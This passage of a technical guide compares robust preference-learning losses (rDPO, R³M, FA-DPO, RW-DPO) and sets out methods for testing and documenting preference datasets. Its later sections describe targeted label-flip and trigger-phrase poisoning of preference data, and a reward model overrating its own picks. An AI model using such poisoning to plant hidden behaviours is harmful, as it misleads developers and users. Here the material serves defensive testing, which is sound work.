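The correction also magnifies chance variation. In a simplified model, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that at a flip rate of ε, rDPO needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula is undefined.

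### Wrong flip rates and label smoothing

The team has to supply ε, which it can't read off the dataset. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, and a fifth of the labels are flipped at random. The recorded share for A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. With many such pairs, the losses lead to very different predictions:

| Loss | Assumed flip rate | Predicted chance that A wins | Margin |
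|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 74% | 1.05 |
| rDPO | 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| rDPO | 20% (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| rDPO | 30% | approaches 100% | grows without limit |
| Label smoothing | 20% | 64% | 0.59 |

If the assumed rate is too low, rDPO corrects only part of the shrinkage. If the assumed rate is at least 26%, the recorded share for B, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training has no natural stopping point.

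Ray Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate of wrong labels by cross-validation. A team could instead estimate it by having experts relabel a random sample, but with 200 pairs the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so a true rate of 20% could look like 25%. A value near the bottom of the plausible range is safer.

Label smoothing, which is called conservative DPO (cDPO) when applied to DPO, uses the loss

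(1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m) = L(m) + εm

Label smoothing adds a term with the opposite sign from the one in rDPO, so it penalises large margins. As the table shows, it doesn't undo the effect of flips on average, and it moves the prediction further from the truth. It helps by limiting overconfidence. When each pair has a single label, a large model can memorise that label, and the ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With smoothing at 20%, the loss for a single label is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where the model gives the recorded choice an 80% chance.

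By contrast, rDPO trains the model more strongly towards every recorded label, including the flipped ones. The resulting errors cancel out only if the model learns from many similar pairs together instead of memorising each one.

To test rDPO, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 pairs labelled by a sentiment classifier, left out pairs with nearly equal scores, and flipped each label with a probability of 40%. On the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, the reviews averaged 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. DPO with clean labels also reached 0.99. Using the same correction to train a separate reward model raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94.

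These flips were random, as rDPO assumes. Results are less consistent on public datasets with their original labels. On HH-RLHF, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, rDPO improved Llama-2 7B's win rate over its starting point by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing. But *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) compared DPO and rDPO on three datasets with two larger models, and rDPO did better in only two of the six cases. The measure was how often a reward model preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. With OPT-13B, this averaged 58.4% for DPO and 56.3% for rDPO. With Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 73.7% for DPO and 73.5% for rDPO.

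### A separate error term for each label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. Their method, R³M, gives every label its own error term, δ, in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(recorded choice) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m + δ)))

Training adds a penalty of λ × |δ| to the loss, which keeps most of the error terms at zero. For a given margin, the best value is

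δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0)

With λ = 0.75, the logarithm is −1.10, so a label gets an error term only if the model gives the recorded choice less than a 25% chance. A label with a margin of −4 gets δ = 2.90.

R³M's error term accounts for part of the conflict between the label and the model, but the label keeps most of its influence. With λ set to 0.75, R³M reduces the gradient magnitude for a label with a margin of −4 from 0.98 to 0.75, which is the maximum for any label. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.65 to 0.85 for summarisation.

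They prove that the learned rewards are accurate if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, it could grow with the square root of the dataset's size, from 100 outliers in 10,000 pairs to 1,000 in a million. A constant flip rate of 20% breaks the condition, because the number of wrong labels then grows in proportion to the dataset, from 2,000 to 200,000. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, object that the share of wrong labels in real preference data doesn't shrink as a team collects more.

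The proof also doesn't show that R³M's error terms help, because it uses a penalty so high that they are all zero. (The proof sets λ to 1/n for a loss averaged over n pairs, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above.) Without error terms, R³M is ordinary Bradley–Terry training, so the proof shows that ordinary training already tolerates a few outliers. The case for the error terms therefore depends on experiments.

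Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on two datasets without adding any errors, and had Claude 3 Sonnet compare the trained model's responses to 800 prompts with the starting model's. Adding R³M to DPO raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on HH-RLHF and from 57.7% to 62.1% on a summarisation dataset. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the results are encouraging but not conclusive. R³M gave error terms to 1.2% of the HH-RLHF labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels. Those shares depend on λ, so they aren't estimates of the corruption rate.

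Researchers tested R³M on simulated robots by flipping the labels of the clearest pairs and measuring performance relative to what the robot achieved using the true reward. For a four-legged robot with 6.25% of labels flipped, R³M scored 0.92 and ordinary training 0.88. With 12.5% flipped, the scores were 0.82 and 0.75. With 25% flipped, outliers were no longer rare and both methods did poorly, with R³M scoring 0.26 and ordinary training 0.21.

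### Flips that depend on the pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on long or confusing responses than on short, clear ones. FA-DPO, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, presented at the AAAI conference, therefore estimates a separate flip probability, εₓ, for each pair. If p is the model's probability for the recorded choice before any flip, then

P(recorded choice) = (1 − εₓ) × p + εₓ × (1 − p)

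FA-DPO uses the CrowdBT formula with a reliability for each pair instead of each annotator. It predicts εₓ, the probability that a pair's label is flipped, with a logistic regression on three kinds of feature: the lengths of the responses, the probabilities the language model assigns them, and their DPO reward scores. Each feature uses an average or an absolute difference, so swapping the two responses doesn't change it. Training alternates between the flip predictor and the language model.

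The next table compares how strongly one label pushes its own margin up under each method. A negative number means the label pushes it down.

| Method | Model agrees with the label (margin 2) | Model is undecided (0) | Model strongly disagrees (−4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| R³M, λ = 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
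| FA-DPO, εₓ = 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| FA-DPO, εₓ = 0.8 | −0.23 | −0.30 | −0.01 |

FA-DPO almost ignores a label that the model strongly contradicts, and it treats a label as reversed if the estimated flip probability is above 50%. This works well if the model is right, but a model that is wrong will learn very little from the correct labels that contradict it.

Xu and colleagues prove that the language model learns the right preferences if the flip probabilities are accurate, and that the flip predictor converges if the language model's preferences are accurate. Neither result shows that the two will correct each other when both start out wrong. In one experiment with 20% of labels flipped, the language model's accuracy was 77–85% when the researchers alternated between training the two from the start, and 97–99% when they trained the flip predictor first.

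In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, using a randomly initialised logistic model to choose which ones. They then measured how often the trained model scored the better response higher on unaltered test pairs.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, 20% flipped | Llama-3.1-8B, 40% flipped | Mistral-7B, 20% flipped | Mistral-7B, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
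| DPO | 73.89% | 64.96% | 71.35% | 62.05% |
| Label smoothing | 75.22% | 65.70% | 72.99% | 63.24% |
| rDPO | 73.96% | 63.99% | 71.95% | 63.10% |
| FA-DPO | 78.80% | 78.87% | 78.05% | 78.49% |

FA-DPO also had higher win rates against the starting model than DPO did. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rates for Llama were 68.5% with FA-DPO and 56.1% with DPO, and for Mistral they were 59.0% and 35.4%. rDPO did no better than DPO overall, so its assumption that flips are random evidently matters.

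This test favours FA-DPO, because the simulated flips came from the same kind of model that FA-DPO uses to find them. The researchers made the task somewhat harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features. Real mistakes may depend on information FA-DPO doesn't have, such as whether the annotator knows any medicine. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, FA-DPO raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Pythia-1B, from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO.

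### What one label can reveal

No loss function can find every flip when each pair has one label, because an honest person sometimes prefers the response that most people reject. Suppose we know that 10% of labels are flipped, and that people honestly prefer A to B 73% of the time, which is a margin of 1. If a label favours B, the chance that it is a flip is

0.1 × 0.73 / (0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.27) = 23%

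The other 77% of such labels are honest minority choices. With a margin of 4, the chance that such a label is a flip rises to 86%. Luo and colleagues prove that identifying all the flips in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of about log n, or 9.2 for 10,000 pairs. At that margin, only about one person in 10,000 would honestly choose the other response.

RW-DPO gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. Labels that match the model's preference, or conflict with it only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1. Stronger conflicts reduce the weight, and at 0 the method treats the label as reversed. It measures conflicts relative to the spread of margins in the dataset because otherwise, as the model grew more confident, it would flag more and more labels.

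Unlike R³M's guarantee, RW-DPO's holds even when a fixed share of labels is flipped, but it assumes a simple linear model, margins that grow with the dataset, and a first fit that points in roughly the right direction. In tests on a language model with 10–30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, and it exceeded the win rate of DPO trained on clean labels. That last result suggests part of the gain comes from something other than undoing flips, perhaps from giving less weight to hard pairs.

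During training, *PLC-DPO* (2026) corrects both flipped labels and forced choices between equally good responses. It estimates how likely each pair is to be clean, flipped or tied, and mixes the corresponding losses.

### Arbitrary changes to a fixed share of records

All the methods above assume that the prompts and responses are sound. As explained earlier, Mandal and colleagues allow an attacker to change up to a share ε of the records in any way, and fit the reward model to the rest. Finding the best subset exactly is generally too hard, so they alternate between two steps:

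1. Keep the share 1 − ε of records whose labels are most probable under the current reward model.
2. Refit the reward model to those records, and repeat until the fit barely improves.

If ε is 5%, each round leaves out 500 of 10,000 records, and a record left out in one round can return in the next. Since an attacker can also alter the responses, the method first rescales the records' features and filters out unusual ones. When the data cover some situations poorly, the method trains the final system to do well even under the least favourable reward function consistent with the data.

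The guarantees require rewards to be a linear function of known, fixed features. A language model's internal features change during training, so the closest equivalent would be to freeze the model and fit only the final layer that produces the score. *RLHFPoison* tested a single round of much the same idea, dropping the 5% of pairs with the highest loss, and found that it did little to stop the attack. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* addresses the narrower problem of deliberate flips.

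### Can robust training replace cleaning?

PrefCleanBench provides the broadest comparison. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with eight algorithms, including rDPO, on uncleaned data and on data from which they had removed the pairs that a majority of reward models rejected. Cleaning raised the average reward in 30 of the 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. The results for DPO and rDPO were:

| Algorithm and data | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
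|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, uncleaned | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| DPO, cleaned | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| rDPO, uncleaned | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
| rDPO, cleaned | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

On all four datasets, ordinary DPO trained on uncleaned data scored higher than rDPO trained on cleaned data. Cleaning also helped rDPO about as much as it helped DPO, except on PKU-SafeRLHF. Taken at face value, these results are strong evidence for cleaning the data and against relying on rDPO.

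However, Yeh and Li list one set of training settings, including the learning rate, for all the algorithms. rDPO gives every label a larger gradient, so it may need a lower learning rate. Yeh and Li also don't list a flip rate for rDPO. If the flip rate was 0, rDPO and DPO were the same algorithm, and the gap between 4.24 and 6.00 came from chance differences between training runs. If it was too high, the loss rewarded ever larger margins. Chance may matter in any case, because cleaning raised the score of another algorithm, ORPO, from 4.04 to 6.51 on UltraFeedback but changed its scores on the other datasets by only about 0.2 to 0.3.

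Cleaning can also remove prompts that no response could answer well, whereas rDPO only corrects for flipped labels. rDPO assumes that the errors are random, and nobody knows whether that is true of these datasets. A fairer test would add a known number of flips, tune each algorithm separately, and repeat every combination of cleaning and training several times.

Bukharin and colleagues also tried filtering out pairs with a low reward margin and retraining, which takes twice as much computation as R³M. Filtering gave a slightly higher win rate than R³M on summarisation (62.6% against 62.1%) but a much lower one on HH-RLHF (55.1% against 64.1%).

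Afzali and colleagues found that combining better data with a robust loss can improve results. They trained a small language model on 30% of the original labels, used it to relabel the other pairs, and gave more weight to pairs it labelled with high confidence. Compared with training on the original labels, this raised DPO's average result by 1.9 percentage points with both larger models, OPT-13B and Qwen2.5-14B. The robust loss, rDPO, gained 6.4 points with OPT-13B and 3.8 with Qwen2.5-14B, and finished ahead of DPO. Each result comes from a single run.

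On this evidence, robust training is best treated as an addition to cleaning.

### Choosing a training method

A robust loss can make a model worse when most labels are correct, so a team should always train a second model with an ordinary loss and compare the two on trusted pairs.

| Suspected fault | Training method | Main condition or alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips at a measured rate | rDPO | Many similar pairs, and a cautious estimate of the rate |
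| Random flips at an unknown rate | Ordinary DPO, perhaps with light label smoothing | Smoothing also weakens correct preferences |
| A few extreme errors | R³M | The errors must be rare |
| More errors on long or difficult pairs | FA-DPO | The errors must follow features that the method uses |
| Forced choices between equal responses | *PLC-DPO* | If the original votes include ties, use those instead |
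| Arbitrary changes to a known share of records | The trimmed fit of Mandal and colleagues | The guarantees cover only linear rewards |
| Careless annotators with many labels each | Annotator weights, such as CrowdBT's | Requires annotator identifiers |
| Reversed labels throughout one subject | None | Have qualified people relabel the subject |
| Planted text with correct labels | None | Trace the source and withdraw its records |
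| Missing judgments | None | Reweight the answers or collect more |
| Honest differences in values | None | Keep the individual votes and choose a voting rule |
| Half or more of the labels wrong | None | Check for swapped columns, then collect new labels |

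## Testing a dataset before it is used

The usual way to test a preference dataset is to train a reward model on most of the pairs and measure how often it scores the preferred response higher in the remaining pairs. This held-out accuracy can be high even when many labels are wrong, so a team needs other evidence before it uses the data.

### Why held-out accuracy is a weak test

Held-out pairs usually come from the same annotators and guidelines as the training pairs, so they contain the same kinds of error. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, and 15% of the test labels are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71%. A model that ranks 85% correctly would have a measured accuracy of 74.5%, so a true gain of 5 points would appear as a gain of 3.5.

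Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones, because a model that learns the pattern scores better on test data containing the same errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes this problem in a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. Nobody had specified the boundaries between some categories, and the same kinds of errors appeared in the training, validation and test sets. Models trained on the data were confident in the wrong labels, so finding the error rate required human review. In preference data, a guideline that leads annotators to favour long responses could have the same effect.

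Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the reward margin, which random flips shrink. If people prefer one response 75% of the time, the margin is 1.10. Flipping 10% of the labels lowers it to 0.85 and flipping 30% lowers it to 0.41, but accuracy doesn't change until half of the labels are flipped. Real models lose some accuracy, but often not much. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), random noise in a quarter of the HelpSteer2 labels lowered a reward model's score on the RewardBench test from 84.3% to 80.4%.

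Finally, an average can hide a severe drop in accuracy on a small subject. If 1% of test pairs concern doses of medicine, and a model's accuracy on those pairs falls from 80% to 20%, that alone lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In March 2026, *Aligning to Illusions* measured this insensitivity. Besides the swapped-choice experiments described earlier, Wu randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on the results, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu trained five copies of DeBERTa and three of Gemma at each flip rate, each from a different random seed, and tested them all on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

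The table gives the results for the smaller model. The last column shows how often a statistical test could distinguish a model trained on flipped labels from one trained on the original labels, based on which test pairs each model got right.

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Comparisons that revealed the flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 100% |
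| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

Few teams would worry about a fall of 0.9 points, but the average margin was already shrinking quickly. It halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger, according to Wu's fitted curves. The true margin of 1.10 in the example above would halve at a flip rate of 23%. At a flip rate of 10%, the smaller model also changed its choice on 11% of the test pairs. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation, since models trained on the same data with different seeds also disagree on some pairs.

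Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels are wrong. If so, flipping a random 10% of the labels makes about 20% of them wrong.

Wu also tested two selective ways of flipping 30% of the labels. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed 40% of the smaller model's choices, while flipping those with the largest margins left most of the signal intact and changed 23%. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns.

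That is true of correct labels, but under the Bradley–Terry loss, flipped labels affect training most on clear pairs. Reversing a 52% preference also changes much less than reversing a 95% one. In the robot experiments from the last section, flipping a quarter of the labels on the clearest pairs ruined ordinary training. Until someone repeats Wu's result and explains the difference, a team should test both kinds of flip.

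To test whether smaller margins matter in use, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model pick the best from up to 64 of them, and scored the picks with a separate HH-RLHF reward model trained on the original labels. When the model doing the picking was also trained on the original labels, its picks scored 0.335 higher than random ones. With half of the training labels flipped, the gain was zero, so the picks were no better than random. But every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a team that looked only at those scores would have thought the responses kept improving. Wu didn't have people rate the picks or train a language model on the scores.

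### A test plan

The most important safeguard is a random sample of human-verified pairs, drawn before cleaning starts and never used in cleaning, whether to tune a filter, choose a model or guide an LLM judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used its gold items for all three, so they could no longer provide an independent test. Its team kept a separate human-labelled set as a sanity check, and the results didn't affect the pipeline.

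Detecting a small improvement takes a large sample. Suppose two reward models disagree on 12% of pairs, where the better one is right on 7% of all pairs and the other on 5%. A test needs about 2,300 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this 2-point difference. With 500 pairs, the margin of error for the difference is about 3 points, so the better model could look worse.

Next, the team can train several small reward models on each version of the dataset, changing only the random seed, and compare their margins on the human-verified pairs. With five models on each side, Wu could detect even the 10% flip rate. The base model and training settings must stay the same, because they also affect margins. A dataset may also produce smaller margins because its paired responses are closer in quality, even if it has no more errors. To judge the size of a difference, the team can flip a further 10%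 of the labels in a copy of the dataset and measure how far the margin falls.

The team should break results down by subject and by annotator group, and check how often the reward model agrees with each group's votes. If cleaning raises average agreement from 70% to 72% but lowers it from 70% to 62% for one group, the filter has probably removed that group's preferences along with the errors. Agreement measured on 50 test pairs has a margin of error of about 11 points, so rare but dangerous subjects need extra pairs.

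To test whether a filter removes the right pairs, the team should compare it with removing the same number of pairs at random. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for image labels in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. Retraining without the examples their method flagged raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average, but removing the same number at random did not. PrefCleanBench lacked this comparison. For preference data, the team should also compare the filtered data with a second random subset that has the same mix of subjects, because a filter can raise scores just by removing difficult subjects.

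### Testing the trained model's own responses

A reward model can do well on a fixed set of pairs and still fail when it is used to train a language model, because the language model starts to write responses unlike those in the set. *R-Align* (2026) used two language models with similar scores on reward-model benchmarks, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to supervise the training of a third. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the trained model's performance collapsed under RRM-32B, while under Qwen3-14B it kept improving at general tasks, science, code and following instructions.

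In *RewardBench 2* (2025), language models trained with reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark were of similar quality. Quality dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different base models or were trained on different kinds of prompts. A dataset that works for one project may therefore fail in another.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this gap. Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a wrong score has little effect if the language model almost never writes the response being scored. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help by steering training away from it. The researchers' measures, which weight mistakes by their likely harm, usually predicted the final result better than accuracy did, though sometimes still poorly.

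The direct test is to train a language model on the dataset and have people judge its responses at several points during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) runs an equivalent test on questions with an answer key, comparing the reward with the correctness of all 25,600 responses the model wrote in each training run and checking whether the gap grows. Preference data has no answer key, but a few hundred human comparisons at each checkpoint can serve the same purpose.

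The team should also test abilities that the dataset isn't supposed to affect. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, reports that using the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably weakened other skills, especially coding. Only the prompts came from the dataset, and a separate reward model supplied the scores, so checking the dataset's labels would not have revealed the problem.

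### A planted-error test

Nobody can count the errors a filter misses in a real dataset, because the wrong labels are unknown. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which concerns data mined from scientific papers, avoids this problem by adding known errors.

Suppose a team copies a dataset of 10,000 pairs and flips 500 randomly chosen labels in the copy. Its filter then flags 2,400 pairs, including 350 of the 500 with flipped labels. Recall, the share of planted errors that the filter finds, is 350 / 500 = 70%, with a 95% interval of about 66% to 74%. Flagging 2,400 pairs at random would have found about 120 of the planted errors.

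The filter's precision is at least 350 / 2,400, or about 15%, but its exact value is unknown because the other 2,050 flagged pairs may include any number of errors that were already in the dataset. Measuring it requires human review of those pairs. *To Err Is Human* (2025) similarly tested an AI that looks for mistakes in research papers, estimating recall from planted mistakes and precision from human review of what the AI flagged in a random sample of papers.

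The team draws 200 of the 2,050 at random, and reviewers find that 80 have the wrong label. The estimate is 40%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) = 6.8 points

so the interval runs from about 33% to 47%. The 2,050 pairs therefore contain about 820 original errors, and probably between 680 and 960. If we include the planted errors, the filter's precision in the test is (350 + 820) / 2,400 = 49%. But the real dataset won't contain the planted errors, so 40% is the better guide. That is too low to justify flipping the flagged labels.

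Reviewers should also see pairs that the filter did not flag. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels online products automatically, first counted errors only where its models disagreed and estimated that 92.6% of its labels were right. Experts then checked labels on which the models agreed and found some errors, which lowered the estimate to 90.5%.

In the example, 7,450 pairs are neither planted nor flagged. If reviewers find 20 wrong labels in a random 200 of them, these pairs contain about 745 errors. Adding the 820 real errors that the filter found gives about 1,565 errors among the 9,500 unaltered pairs, or 16%. The filter's recall on real errors is then about 52%, with an interval of roughly 41% to 63%. Its recall was higher on the planted errors, which suggests that they were easier to spot than the real ones.

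The reviewers shouldn't know which pairs the filter flagged. For *VERDICT* (2026), a chemist reviewed 400 labels of chemical structures without knowing the system's reliability rating for each one. The review also revealed a kind of nonsense label that the filter had missed, and a search then found 20 of these among 6,320 labels. For the preference dataset, three judgments on each of the 400 sampled pairs would cost $120 to $840 at the prices given earlier. After the test, the team must delete the copy with the planted errors so that nobody trains on it by accident.

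### Random flips and a targeted adversary

Planted errors are useful only if they resemble the errors the team worries about. In a dataset with 1,000 image classes, Li and colleagues detected 97% of the labels they had changed to a random species, but only 49% of those they had changed to a related one. The RW-DPO method of Luo and colleagues detected 95% of flipped preferences in a simulation that flipped only pairs with a clear preference, and 91% of its flags were correct. On a language model trained on data with random flips, it detected about 30% of the flips, and at most half of its flags were correct.

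An adversary widens the gap. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 pairs from SHP, choosing the pairs in three ways. The table shows how far a linear model trained on each altered dataset ended up from one trained on clean labels. A distance of 0 means the two models give identical predictions.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest individual effect | Flips aimed at a chosen behaviour |
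|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO with the correct flip rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DPO after removing the 30% of pairs whose flips could have the most effect | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |

Of ten methods tested, rDPO performed best against random flips and worst against targeted ones. A team that tested only with random flips would choose rDPO, and would then be worse off against an attacker than if it had used no defence.

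The filter in the last row found about 30% of the random flips and 42% of the aimed ones, yet the aimed flips did far more damage. A team therefore needs to measure both the filter's recall and the trained model's behaviour. A 30% attack is extreme, but the same applies to smaller ones.

A more realistic test would give a colleague full knowledge of the filter and let them flip 100 labels on one subject, all from one simulated account. The team would then check whether anyone notices and how the trained model behaves on that subject. A separate test can plant correctly labeled pairs with a rare phrase in every preferred response, to see whether source tracing finds them. Passing these tests suggests that the defenses work against the attacks the colleague thought of, but a real attacker may think of others.

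### What to publish with the dataset

Dataset documentation often leaves out the facts needed to judge the labels. *VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known medical imaging datasets and found that they averaged 8% of the available points for provenance and 25% for records of quality.

The usual standard is a datasheet, a list of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents and maintenance. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), it asks about errors and noise but doesn't deal specifically with security. *TEDI* (2025) adds a checklist that includes annotator demographics, results by group, a process for removing records, and version numbers. For preference data, a team should publish at least the following:

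| Subject | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Sources | Where prompts, responses and labels came from, how many came from each source, and who could submit them |
| Overlap | How many people judged each pair, with their individual votes under pseudonyms where privacy allows |
| Missingness | How many judgments annotators skipped or left unfinished, by subject, language and annotator group |
| Removals | What each filter removed, as a share of each subject's and each group's pairs |
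| Quality | The estimated error rate with its interval, how reviewers chose and judged the sample, and the results of planted-error tests |
| Versions | A number and cryptographic hash for each version, a list of changes, and a way to report faults |

*ProactBench* (2026) provides this kind of information both as a datasheet for people and as a file in Croissant, a standard format that software can read and check. The team should publish the size of its human-verified sample and the results, but not the pairs, which could end up in someone's training data. It should also merge very small groups before publication, since a count for the only two annotators from one country could identify them.

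### When to stop a release

The team should set its limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. The right limit depends on the use, because a dataset for writing poems can tolerate more errors than one for medical advice. Any of the following should stop a release until someone has dealt with the cause:

- The upper end of the interval for the error rate is above the limit. In the example, the estimate is 16% and the upper end about 20%, so the dataset would fail a limit of 15% or even 18%.
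- A sensitive subject has too few checks. Finding no errors in n randomly chosen pairs rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/n. It therefore takes 60 clean pairs to rule out a rate above 5%, and 300 to rule out one above 1%.
- A filter removes a much larger share of one group's pairs than of others', and reviewers find that most of the removed labels were sound.
- A source contains a suspicious pattern that nobody can explain. The team can release the rest of the data without that source.
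- The trained model's reward rises while people's ratings of its responses fall, or the model gets worse on a sensitive subject even though the average improves.
- The records are too poor for the team to withdraw a bad batch later.

If training on the cleaned data works no better than training on a random subset of the same size, the team can still release the dataset, but it should not apply the filter.
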